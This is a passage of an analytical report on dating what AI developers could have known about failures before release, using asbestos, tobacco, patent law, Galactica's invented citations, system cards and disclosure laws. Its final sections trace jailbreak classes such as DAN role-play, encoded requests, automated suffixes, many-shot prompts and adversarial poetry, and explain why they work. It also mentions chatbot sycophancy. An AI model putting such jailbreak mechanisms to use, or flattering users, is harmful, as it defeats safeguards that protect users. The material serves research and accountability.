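The dangers of asbestos became known at different times for different diseases. Doctors had described asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, by the 1920s, and in 1930 a British government report found it in about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers examined. Case reports of lung cancer in such workers followed in the 1930s, but Richard Doll's statistical study appeared only in 1955. The paper that convinced many doctors that asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, came out in 1960. So a manufacturer in 1940 could not plausibly claim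 ignorance of the asbestosis risk, but could much more plausibly claim ignorance of the mesothelioma risk.

Company files came to light separately, mostly through lawsuits. In letters from 1935, the president of one American manufacturer and a lawyer for another agreed that the less people said about asbestos, the better. These letters are strong evidence against the two companies, but they don't show what a small firm that bought asbestos for its own products could have known.

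Historians disagreed about the British manufacturer Turner & Newall despite having good records. Geoffrey Tweedale, who used the company's archive, judged it harshly, while Peter Bartrip was far more lenient. Much of their disagreement was about what people could fairly expect of a company at the time, which could not be settled from the documents alone.

Two of these habits are just as useful for AI. Each failure mode needs its own chronology, because knowing that chatbots make factual errors is different from knowing that they obey instructions hidden in web pages, just as knowing about asbestosis is different from knowing about mesothelioma. The public record also needs to be kept separate from the company's files.

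Asbestos stayed the same while doctors studied it for half a century, but a developer may replace an AI model within months. Medical findings also usually went through an editor, while many AI findings appear in preprints and posts that no one has checked. However, a reader can often test a claim about a chatbot the same day by entering the same prompt, whereas asbestos diseases took decades to appear. A post that names the model and gives the exact prompts therefore deserves more weight than its informal style suggests. An investigator may be unable to repeat the test years later if the developer has withdrawn the model.

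### What patent examiners count as public

No one can patent an invention that is already public, so patent examiners search earlier publications, which they call prior art. A document counts as prior art if people "interested and ordinarily skilled in the subject matter" could have found it with reasonable diligence, even if there is no proof that anyone read it.

The USPTO illustrates the test with court decisions. A doctoral thesis counted because a university library had catalogued and shelved it. Other theses did not count because they were indexed only on cards filed by student name in a shoe box in a chemistry library. A technical report on a university website also did not count, because the site listed reports only by author or year and its keyword search was unreliable. A reader might have had to skim hundreds of titles to find it. But fourteen slides pasted on poster boards for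 about three days at two industry events did count, since experts could see and freely copy them.

The most useful precedent for AI forum posts is a dispute over voting machines. In March 1986 Tom Benson posted a design for an electronic voting booth that printed a ballot for the voter to check. He posted it on the Risks Digest, an online forum about the dangers of computers. A company later patented a similar method and sued its competitors, who pointed to Benson's post. The company replied that the post didn't count unless search engines had indexed it by the relevant date, 7 December 1999. Judge Lourie (2012), writing for the court in *Voter Verified, Inc. v. Premier Election Solutions, Inc.*, rejected this argument. People interested in electronic voting knew the forum, which had more than 100 articles on the subject by 1999, and anyone using its own search tool to look for "ballot" or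 "voting" would have found the post.

By this test, a clearly titled post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where many AI safety researchers publish, would be accessible to a large developer, but a screenshot in a private chat group would not. Posts on general social media fall in between. US examiners consider where a post appeared, who could see it, how long it stayed up and whether people could search for it. Ji and colleagues found researchers writing about closely related problems under "hallucination", "faithfulness" and "factuality", so a diligent search needs to include all three words.

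The patent test is too strict on developers to settle whether they should have acted. A patent examiner searches for a particular invention, while a developer preparing a release does not know which of many possible failures to search for. The developer must also judge whether a finding is true and whether other findings contradict it. A post that would fail the patent test was probably not accessible knowledge. A developer could have found a post that would pass, but may still have had reasonable grounds to give it little weight.

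Evidence that the developer's own staff knew of a post is much stronger than evidence that the post existed. If an employee wrote the post, replied to it or cited it in a company paper before the cut-off date, the company can hardly argue that the post was impossible to find. The investigator still has to check that the citation is to the relevant finding and not to something else in the same document. A citation also doesn't prove that the people who approved the release had read the post, though a large developer should have ways of passing safety findings between teams.

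### Galactica, November 2022

In mid-November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model for science, with a public demo. Its developers had trained it on more than 48 million papers, textbooks and other scientific documents, and hoped it would help people find and combine knowledge. On 17 November they announced that they had "paused the demo for now", according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022).

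By then, users had posted many examples of convincing nonsense. Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible* reported that some of the model's articles cited real researchers for papers that did not exist. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, warned that such texts were dangerous because they looked authoritative. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, defended the model.

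The cut-off date is 15 November, the day the demo opened. The kind of harm is false text that misleads people about science. The mechanism is a model that writes fluent statements and references with no basis in fact. The exact incident is the specific articles that users posted.

Researchers already knew about this kind of harm. Weidinger and colleagues had listed false information among the risks they identified, and *OPT*, a May 2022 paper from a group at Meta itself, came closer to describing this harm. It warned that the group's general-purpose language model could produce false statements and that these could be "particularly harmful" in healthcare and scientific discovery. It cited Weidinger's group on the harm and six earlier papers on the false statements. It also called the technology "premature for commercial deployment", and the group gave only researchers access to the largest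 version.

Galactica's developers knew of the OPT paper, so there is no need to argue about whether a diligent developer would have found it. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) thanks members of the OPT team for their help with software and compares the two models in several tests.

The Galactica paper shows what its developers knew, but not what the field knew beforehand, because it came out with the demo. The developers write that a model may blend pieces of information, which they call hallucination. They report that Galactica chose the true answer to only 26% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. They also say that a way of verifying a model's output is "critical for production applications".

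The developers had also tested how accurately the model cited papers. When they gave it 1,869 passages from papers with a reference missing, the largest version named the right paper 36.6% of the time. It correctly named the papers that had introduced well-known concepts 51.9% of the time for machine learning and 69.1% for other fields. Ordinary search systems scored lower on all three tests, and the developers took this as a sign that language models would become a valuable way to explore the literature.

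In these scores, a wrong citation counts the same whether the paper is real or invented. A search system can only return papers in its index, but Galactica wrote out each title piece by piece and could therefore invent one. The developers could have looked up the titles in a hundred wrong answers to count how many were invented, which would probably have taken less than a day.

It is harder to say whether anyone had already recorded this narrower failure. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Walters and Wilder carried out the first systematic study of invented references in 2023. Their study came after the demo, but users of earlier models may well have noticed the problem and mentioned it on a forum. On this evidence, the kind of harm and the general mechanism were known, invented references were at least knowable,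 and the exact incident was unknowable.

Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, said a year later, in a statement that Willison reproduced, that the team of eight had been overstretched. He said they had known what criticisms to expect and had put four disclaimers about hallucination on the demo, but "should have known better". Because this statement was against his own interest, it is good evidence of what the team knew, although hindsight may have made the problem look more obvious than it had seemed at the time. The developers could also argue that they were not to blame because a free demo with disclaimers was not the "production" use their paper warned about, but they would then be accepting that they had foreseen the failure.

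OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than two weeks after Meta paused its Galactica demo. By then, people had publicly documented that Galactica cited papers that did not exist. So the mechanism behind the invented court decisions in *Mata v. Avianca* was already known when ChatGPT came out, at least from another company's model. The same evidence does not show what was known when Meta released Galactica, because it appeared two days later.

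### Findings on smaller and older models

Developers can object that earlier findings were about a different model. Galactica's developers had some grounds for this objection, because they had trained it on selected scientific writing instead of general web text. But its TruthfulQA score was only five percentage points higher than OPT's, and they concluded that bad training data was not the only cause of false answers.

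They also tested Galactica in five sizes, so readers can see what a study of a small version would have revealed about the largest. Size means the number of parameters, the values that a model adjusts in training. The last column gives the share of answers that were not valid names in a test where the model had to name a chemical compound from its formula.

| Parameters | Right paper for a passage | TruthfulQA score | Invalid chemical names |
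|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.1% | 19% | 32.8% |
| 1.3 billion | 15.9% | 19% | 12.0% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.0% | 19% | 12.3% |
| 30 billion | 31.5% | 24% | 9.7% |
| 120 billion | 36.6% | 26% | 9.2% |

A researcher with only the 1.3-billion-parameter version would have found all three problems but misjudged how common one of them was in the largest version. The researcher would have expected the largest version to name the wrong paper 84% of the time, when the actual rate was 63%. Estimates for the other two measures would have been close.

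Newer models still invented references, but how often depended on the task as well as the model. Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5, the type of model behind the first ChatGPT, were invented, compared with 18% of those from its successor, GPT-4. In a 2024 study, GPT-4 and two newer models filled in missing references in machine learning papers, and about a third of their suggestions did not match a real paper.

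An old finding is more relevant to a new model if the same cause is still present, if the problem appears in models of several sizes or from several companies, and if it isn't shrinking so fast that it should have disappeared. It is less relevant if the developer has removed the cause, for example by making the model look up every reference in a database. A highly relevant finding gives the developer a reason to rerun the old test, though it does not prove that the new model will fail. Rerunning the test often takes little work because the questions already exist.

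A test that finds no failure in a small model is weaker evidence about a larger one. Kolt points out that larger models can acquire new abilities without warning, and that harms can appear just as suddenly. A developer who relied on tests of a small version would have to explain why the failure could not emerge in a larger one.

### Warnings that came to nothing

To take account of warnings that did not come true, an investigator can borrow two measures from the study of search engines and medical tests:

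precision = warned failures that occurred ÷ all warned failures

recall = failures that someone had warned of ÷ all failures

Suppose that by the cut-off date, researchers have warned of 60 different failures in a type of model. Over the next three years, 15 failures occur, including 12 that researchers had warned of. Recall is 12 ÷ 15, or 80%, and precision is 12 ÷ 60, or 20%.

A critic can truthfully say that researchers predicted four out of five of the failures, and the developer can truthfully reply that four out of five of the warnings came to nothing. On the cut-off date nobody could tell which 12 of the 60 warnings would prove correct, so a single warning was weak evidence that its failure was coming. The developer also didn't know that only 20% of the warnings would prove correct, and could only have estimated that share from how earlier warnings had turned out.

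A weak warning can still justify a cheap test. Suppose that each of the 12 failures does $1 million of harm and that testing for any one of the 60 warnings costs $10,000. Testing for all of them costs $600,000 and could prevent up to $12 million of harm. Even if only one failure in ten were caught and fixed, the tests would prevent about $1.2 million of harm and be worth running. At $300,000 per test, the total would be $18 million, and the developer could reasonably refuse to test for everything. This calculation applies the Hand formula to a whole list of warnings. It leaves out the cost of fixing what the tests find, which may be much larger than the cost of the tests.

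It is better to calculate precision separately for warnings about failures demonstrated in experiments and warnings about failures that were only imagined. Warnings about demonstrated failures will usually have higher precision and give the developer more reason to act.

Both measures depend on what counts as a match between a warning and a failure. Kolt discusses "black swans", Nassim Taleb's term for extreme events that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. After such an event, people can often find an old sentence that seems to describe it. In the invented example, the three failures that nobody had predicted could easily be miscounted as predicted in this way, so an investigator needs to set the rule for a match before looking at the outcomes.

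### The early risk lists

To calculate precision for real warnings, an investigator needs a complete list of them, including the forgotten ones. The early catalogues of risks are the best place to start. Weidinger and colleagues' list from December 2021 has 21 entries in six areas, ranging from leaking private information and helping with cyberattacks to damaging the environment and undermining creative work. Derczynski and colleagues set out these entries in full. Another catalogue, by Renee Shelby and colleagues, has 20 entries in five areas.

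No one appears to have published a systematic comparison of Weidinger's list with later events. The list would easily score well. One entry is "disseminating false or misleading information", which a chatbot with many users would almost certainly do. Most of the other entries are about as broad, so nearly all of them might come true without helping a developer decide what to test. Derczynski and colleagues similarly call such catalogues "too broad" for assessing the risks of a particular product.

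To score the entries fairly, reviewers would have to break each one into mechanisms and give each mechanism a deadline and a type of product. "Material harm from poor information in law" might become "within two years, a chatbot invents a court decision that a lawyer then cites". But anyone who writes this now already knows about *Mata v. Avianca*. The rewriters would have to be people who did not know the outcomes, or at least work only from what Weidinger and colleagues wrote in 2021.

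The 2022 version of the catalogue separates risks that researchers had already observed in language models from those they only anticipated. Only the anticipated risks test foresight, but the observed ones were stronger warnings for a developer with a later cut-off date.

The list also has a problem with recall, because the cyberattack by AI agents in the California complaint does not fit any of the 21 entries well. The entry on cyberattacks is about people who use a model to write malicious code. Other researchers were already writing in 2021 about systems that pursue the wrong goals. Adding their papers to the list would raise recall, but it would also add many warnings that have not come true and probably lower precision.

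## System cards and other documents written by developers

A published warning shows that a developer could have known about a risk. If the developer's own staff wrote the warning, there is no need to establish that it had reached them. Most large developers now publish a system card with each important model, describing the tests they ran, the risks they know of and the safeguards they added. These cards are the strongest public evidence of what a developer knew, but a risk's absence from a card is poor evidence that the developer was unaware of it.

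### What a company's own words can prove

A system card usually describes the same model that later fails, so the developer can't object that the card's findings came from a smaller or older one. Companies also have little reason to invent flaws in their own products, which makes an admission more believable than a claim that a model is safe. In US federal courts, the rule against hearsay excludes many statements made outside court, but it doesn't stop a plaintiff from using a company's own statements against it.

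A system card's publication date gives only the latest date by which the developer knew what the card reports. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) came out on 8 August, almost three months after the model's release in May. Outside testers had worked on the model from early March until late June, so a finding in the card could date from before or after the launch. An investigator using a cut-off date in May can rely on the finding only if OpenAI stated when it was made or other records give the date.

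A company may leave a risk out of a card because nobody tested for it, the tests found nothing, staff thought it too minor to mention, or someone preferred not to publish it. OpenAI described the risks in the GPT-4o card as "illustrative, and non-exhaustive". Companies sometimes release a model without a card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the company still had not published one. A spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release, in which case the missing card showed only that Google was slow to publish.

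A flaw's absence from a system card is some evidence that the company didn't know about it, but how strong depends on how often companies disclose the flaws they know about, and nobody knows that rate. Suppose an investigator starts with a 50% chance that the company knew. If companies mention nine out of ten flaws they know about, the omission lowers that chance to 9%. If they mention half, it falls only to 33%, and if they mention one in ten, to 47%.

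### From release reports to 300-page cards

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version about a twelfth of that size. The company feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or produce abusive posts in bulk. It released bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained the delay and what the company had learned from it. They had monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, but found no direct misuse.

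Some of the predictions in OpenAI's report on GPT-2 were accurate. The report warned that GPT-2 was at risk from malicious prompts and that designers of later products would have to plan for hostile users. It also predicted that someone would build a public interface for generating text in bulk, which would let unskilled people misuse a model, though the timing was uncertain. OpenAI itself opened a commercial interface to its next model, GPT-3, in June 2020. Apart from research on bias, the report has little about how a model might harm an honest user who relies on it.

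In 2018, researchers proposed model cards, which are short, standard descriptions of a model. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Meta then formalised the idea of a system card, reasoning that risk comes from the whole product, not just the model. A chatbot's filters and tools, for example, may matter as much as its training.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, first published in March 2023, covers many more ways the model itself could fail. More than 50 outside experts helped test the model, and the card lists twelve areas of risk. One is overreliance, in which users trust a model too much and miss its mistakes. OpenAI urged other developers to consider how changes to a model's style, tone or apparent personality might affect users. In a footnote, it described sycophancy as repeating back a user's preferred answer and noted that larger models could be more prone to it. Two years later,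 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users.

The copy of the GPT-4 system card now on OpenAI's servers is a revised version. It mentions DALL-E 3, an image generator that OpenAI released only in the autumn of 2023, and has no list of changes at the front. An investigator with a cut-off date in 2023 therefore needs an older copy. OpenAI also included the card in its GPT-4 technical report on arXiv, which keeps earlier versions.

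Newer cards are far longer and usually have a change log. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on LessWrong. Anthropic published the card on 9 June. Two days later it replaced the description of a safeguard that it had changed since the release. On 25 June it changed the alignment risk stated in the summary from "low" to "very low", to match a later section. Anthropic also removed a quotation from its *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, after one day because the quotation came from a different model.

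OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a similar change log. Six days after publication, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable. It later corrected some health scores because it had set up the tests incorrectly. A change log shows that the text has changed but often omits the old wording, so investigators still need archived copies.

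### Risks named, risks measured, safeguards claimed and limitations admitted

A system card contains four kinds of statement that prove different things, and people in a dispute can easily quote one as though it were another.

Naming a risk shows that someone at the company had thought of it. The GPT-4 footnote is good evidence that OpenAI knew of sycophancy as a failure mode in March 2023. It gives no figure, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4 flattered people or whether anyone had checked.

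If a developer measured a risk, it had a working test and the resources to run it. This removes most arguments about whether the failure was knowable. OpenAI reported that in internal tests GPT-4 did 19 percentage points better than its predecessor at avoiding false claims about the world. Such a figure applies only to the version tested. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources on its own, but never had access to the final version.

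A good score can also be evidence that some failures were foreseeable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside material in its automated prompt injection tests, up from 96.23% for the previous model. At that rate, about two in every thousand attacks would still succeed. OpenAI could reasonably say that it had made successful attacks rare, but after publishing this result it could not reasonably call the next one unforeseeable.

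A developer that claims a safeguard shows that it took the risk seriously and that at least one precaution was feasible. The claim helps the developer prove that it took care if the safeguard worked as described and covered the people who were harmed. Anthropic admitted that its June 2026 model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, but said it had largely fixed the problem in its own app, claude.ai, by changing the system prompt (the app's standing instructions to the model). Other companies that build products on the model write their own instructions, so their users would not automatically get this protection.

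An admitted limitation is the strongest evidence against a developer, because it shows that the company knew of some remaining risk at release. But a broad admission reveals little about how the model might fail. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI wrote that the model's safeguards "remain brittle in some cases", which would fit almost any later failure. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI showed that it knew of a specific mechanism. It gave an example of an attack that puts a harmful role into the instructions normally reserved for the application's developer, and called this one of the most effective ways of breaking the model.

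The GPT-4o system card shows that OpenAI treated two risks differently. Testers had occasionally heard the model imitate the user's voice. OpenAI trained a classifier to stop this and reported that it caught every meaningful departure from the approved voices in internal tests. Testers had also spoken to the model as if they had bonded with it, saying for example, "This is our last day together." OpenAI called these cases apparently benign, gave no measurement and promised further study. Plaintiffs have since alleged, for example in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), that GPT-4o fostered emotional dependence.

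The card shows that OpenAI had identified the risk of emotional dependence by August 2024 and had seen possible early signs of it, but not that a good test was available. A computer can detect the wrong voice in seconds, while emotional dependence may take weeks or months to develop. By September 2026 OpenAI was scoring its models on emotional reliance in tests for users under 18, but this is weak evidence of what it could have measured two years earlier.

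### Rules about how a model should behave

Developers also publish behaviour specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which set out how they want their models to act. A rule against a behaviour shows that someone had imagined it, but not that the model had ever behaved that way or that anyone had tested whether it followed the rule. The February 2025 Model Spec included a rule against sycophancy, yet after withdrawing the GPT-4o update that April, OpenAI said its release process had no specific test for sycophancy.

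A rule is much better evidence that a failure was foreseeable if the company tested the model against it. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against its rules for teenagers in six categories, including self-harm and eating disorders. Anthropic similarly reported how well its June 2026 model followed the constitution. If such a test covers the behaviour in dispute, the investigator can treat that behaviour as a risk the company had measured.

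Changes to a rule are often more informative than the rule itself, because someone had to reconsider the behaviour. According to TIME, lawyers for the family of Adam Raine, who are suing OpenAI over his suicide, allege that the company relaxed its guidelines on self-harm to keep users engaged before it released GPT-4o. The earlier guidelines required the chatbot to refuse such conversations, and the later ones required it not to end them. A company might also make that change because a refusal could leave a suicidal person alone. The two versions prove that OpenAI had thought about these conversations, but not why it changed the rule.

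### How much developers leave out

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) assessed companies rather than single documents in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the best-known audit of these disclosures. They scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much each disclosed about building, testing and distributing its main models. They asked the companies to submit reports, and gathered the information themselves for the six that did not. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

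The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The researchers changed both the questions and the list of companies for 2025, so the fall does not simply mean that companies became more secretive. Part of the rise in 2024 came from a change in method that let companies publish new information in the reports they wrote for the index. An investigator should date such information to the report, even if it describes an older model.

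Companies tended to disclose the results of their risk tests but gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. If a model was trained on the test questions, its score may be reassuring but a poor predictor of how it will behave with real users.

Developers disclose less about agents. Only four of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index had their own system card, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. The index's researchers found no public information for 198 of the 1,350 facts they looked for, and many of these gaps concerned safety. Leon Staufer, who led the update, points out that an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and planning, so a card for the underlying model may miss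 the cause of a failure.

Smaller developers often write little about safety too. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covers 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Over 90% described the model's design and the measures used to evaluate it, but only about 65% had anything on safety evaluation, and much of that was superficial.

A complete card can still describe poor tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard way to present test results, warns that developers may use high completeness scores as proof of careful testing. *Audit Cards* (2025) recommends also recording who carried out a test, what access they had and who reviewed the work. Even then, outsiders may be unable to check the results. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that some headline results depended on Anthropic's internal methods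 or on settings unavailable to the public, and described this as common across the industry.

None of these audits can show how often companies leave out flaws they know about, because the auditors see only what the companies disclose. That rate is needed to decide how much it proves when a company doesn't mention a flaw.

### The incentive to leave risks out

Ramakrishnan argues that liability can discourage developers from publishing what they find. Recent complaints illustrate why, since they use OpenAI's own statements against it. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state's suit over the July 2026 cyberattack contrasts OpenAI's conduct with almost ten years of the company's own warnings about AI and hacking. The Lines complaint quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-4o's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

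Leaving a risk out of a system card protects a company only partly, because a court can still hold it liable for a risk it should have known about. The omission helps most against punitive damages, which US courts generally reserve for conduct worse than carelessness, such as knowingly ignoring a danger. A company can also list so many risks in such general terms that no warning stands out. Such a card has high recall but low precision, and helps neither users nor investigators.

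US law has reduced this incentive in other fields. Federal courts do not let a plaintiff prove negligence by pointing to repairs a company made after an accident, since that would discourage repairs. People suing for damages also cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's official reports on air crashes as evidence. A similar rule for system cards would make it safer for developers to be frank, but it would also take away what may be the only evidence an injured person has.

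### What developers have to publish

California's disclosure law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. They must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks and explain how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

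SB 53's fixed deadline deals with cards that appear weeks late, and its rule on keeping unredacted text preserves evidence for later disputes. But the law defines catastrophic risks narrowly, as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must also arise in particular ways, such as through weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping control. Flattering users or inventing court decisions would not normally qualify, so developers still choose how much to write about such failures.

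The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models give the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on severe risks around the time of release, and keep their records for at least ten years. They have to publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce those risks. Much of this evidence will therefore be dated and preserved but not published.

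Some signs suggest that the duties are having an effect. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), five large developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Wan and colleagues found that signatories of the EU code scored slightly higher than other companies, but more open companies may have been more willing to sign. The laws will probably improve the record of catastrophic risks more than the record of everyday failures, which developers still have an incentive to write little about.

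### Internal files

Internal records can show what a company knew before anyone published it, as the tobacco industry's files did for addiction. Studies published in 1950 are enough to show that the risk of lung cancer from smoking was knowable, but public statements about addiction came much later than the industry's private ones. In 1963 the chief lawyer of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote privately, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". The US Surgeon General described smoking as a habit rather than an addiction in 1964, and did not declare nicotine addictive until 1988. An investigator who relied on the Surgeon General's reports would have dated the company's knowledge 25 years too late.

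The memo, like the asbestos manufacturers' letters, is evidence about one company, not about the field. An AI developer's files could contain similar evidence, such as failed tests of unreleased versions or a request for more testing that a manager refused.

Outsiders seldom see such files in full. The public first learned of the 1963 memo in 1994, after a paralegal had copied documents from a law firm working for the company. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff's lawyers quote the most damaging lines from what may be millions of pages. A company can withhold confidential exchanges with its lawyers, and a US federal judge found in 2006 that cigarette makers had abused this privilege to hide research. Settlements keep many of the remaining documents from the public.

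Researchers studying the tobacco industry can now correct for much of this selection. Legal settlements in 1998 required the companies to open their files, and an archive at the University of California, San Francisco, holds more than 14 million documents. Anyone can use it to read a famous quotation in context.

There is no comparable archive for AI companies. Tech Justice Law quotes an employee as saying of GPT-4o's launch, "We basically failed at the process", but a reader can't see what the employee's colleagues thought. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. Investigators who obtain an internal warning should record who selected it and ask for the rest of the exchange. They should also ask how many other warnings staff gave before the same launch, and how many of those were about problems that never occurred.

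## Records of jailbreaks, vulnerabilities and incidents

Company files seldom reach the public, but people who find a way past a chatbot's refusals often post it online. Their posts, along with research papers, form a dated record of jailbreaks going back to the first weeks of ChatGPT. If a class of jailbreak appeared in that record before a model's release, the developer should normally have tested for it, since that only required rerunning a known attack. Records of vulnerabilities and real-world incidents are also dated, but their contents depend heavily on who reports.

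### Jailbreak classes from 2022 to 2026

As with papers, each class needs the date it first appeared in public. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) followed this rule for MLCommons, an industry group that makes AI benchmarks, in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*. They also searched practitioners' lists, because several important attacks had circulated there before anyone published a paper on them.

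The first jailbreaks used role-play. From late 2022, ChatGPT users asked the model to play a character who ignores its rules, most famously DAN ("Do Anything Now"). *Do Anything Now* (2023) describes a collection of 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023. Users had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, and 803 accounts had posted at least one of those. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), the website JailbreakChat, which ran from early 2023 to 2024, let users vote on which prompts worked. An archived copy of its front page therefore shows roughly how popular a jailbreak was on the day the copy was made.

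*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, July 2023) proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions, but also to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can therefore word a request so that refusing conflicts with the other goals. The second is mismatched generalisation, which means that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the model can understand. For example, a model may have learned to read encoded text without being trained to refuse encoded requests.

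Wei and colleagues used the two causes to design new attacks. They tried about 30 methods, old and new, on 32 harmful requests adapted from the developers' red teaming. Their best combination of techniques worked on 94% of the requests to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 81% of those to Anthropic's Claude v1.3. For every request, at least one method worked on each model. Claude refused all the role-play attacks, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, but this did not protect it from other kinds of attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, resisted the encoded requests only because it couldn't decode them.

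Later that month, Andy Zou and colleagues published a way to generate jailbreaks automatically. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) includes it in a dated list of 32 attacks from November 2022 to November 2024. A program searches for a string of characters that makes a model more likely to comply with a harmful request when added to it. The search needs access to a model's internal workings, but the resulting string can work on other models too. Wei and colleagues had just listed automated discovery and access to a model's internals as open questions. A developer could have used that list to decide what to test, but not to predict the results.

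*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, April 2024) described a jailbreak that fills a single prompt with an invented dialogue in which an assistant answers up to hundreds of harmful questions. The model tends to continue the pattern and answer the real question at the end.

By August 2026, the review *SoK* (2026) listed 116 distinct attacks, including some aimed at AI agents, and 63 defences. Older classes of attack still work. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download) using only classes of attack that were already public. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one, and role-play was still among the most effective techniques. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, possibly because they recognised the form of a jailbreak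 and refused whatever it contained.

A developer releasing a chatbot in late 2026 can't call a role-play jailbreak unforeseeable, and can't easily claim that testing was impractical. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models against four families of automated attack, using 7,826 different harmful requests.

The public list of jailbreaks is still incomplete. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of which came from experienced testers attacking real products. Some had reached Anthropic through its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Until someone publishes such a report, it is evidence only of what Anthropic knew.

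### Telling a variant from a new class

After a successful attack, the developer will tend to call it new, and critics will tend to call it a rewording of an old one. Published classifications can't settle the dispute, because they divide the same attacks differently. Maple and colleagues' February method has four families: small changes of wording or spelling, encodings, open instructions such as role-play, and requests assembled from parts. *BELLS-O* (2026) has three categories, and *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) has seven. *BELLS-O* puts role-play and appeals to authority in the same category, while *Guarding the Guardrails* has separate families for impersonation and persuasion.

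Before adding a class, Maple and colleagues try to fit the attack into an existing one by sharpening the definitions. If that fails, they work out what is new about the attack, look for others that use the same trick, and add a class only if it helps to explain them. This keeps a benchmark consistent from year to year. But people apply this procedure only after seeing the attack, so it does not show what a developer could have expected beforehand.

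*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on every type of attack in its data except one, then tested it on the missing type. Performance fell most for appeals to ethics, which differed most in meaning from the other types. An investigator could train a detector only on attacks from before the cut-off date and test it on the disputed attack. If the detector caught it, that would be good evidence that the attack was a variant of earlier ones, but a miss would not show that it was new, because the detector might be weak.

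A more direct test is whether an already published explanation predicted the new attack. Almost any successful jailbreak can be explained afterwards as mismatched generalisation, since it succeeded where safety training had failed. An explanation should therefore count as predicting an attack only if someone who knew the explanation, but had never seen the attack, would probably have put the attack on a short list of things to try. If so, the attack is a variant and its mechanism was at least knowable.

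### A clear case and a doubtful one

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi et al., November 2025) showed that many models answer harmful requests written as poems. Across 25 models, handwritten poems succeeded 62% of the time on average, and requests automatically converted into poems succeeded about 43% of the time. Both rates were well above those for the same kind of request in prose.

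The 2023 explanation predicted this. Models read and write verse well, but safety training consists mostly of ordinary prose requests. A tester looking for other styles with the same mismatch would quickly think of poetry and perhaps twenty more. Trying a hundred requests in each would take about 2,000 attempts, which a program could easily run. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) also connects the result to Wei and colleagues' work. Poetry was therefore a variant of a known weakness, and a developer releasing a model in the autumn of 2025 could have found it, though the explanation did not give the success rate.

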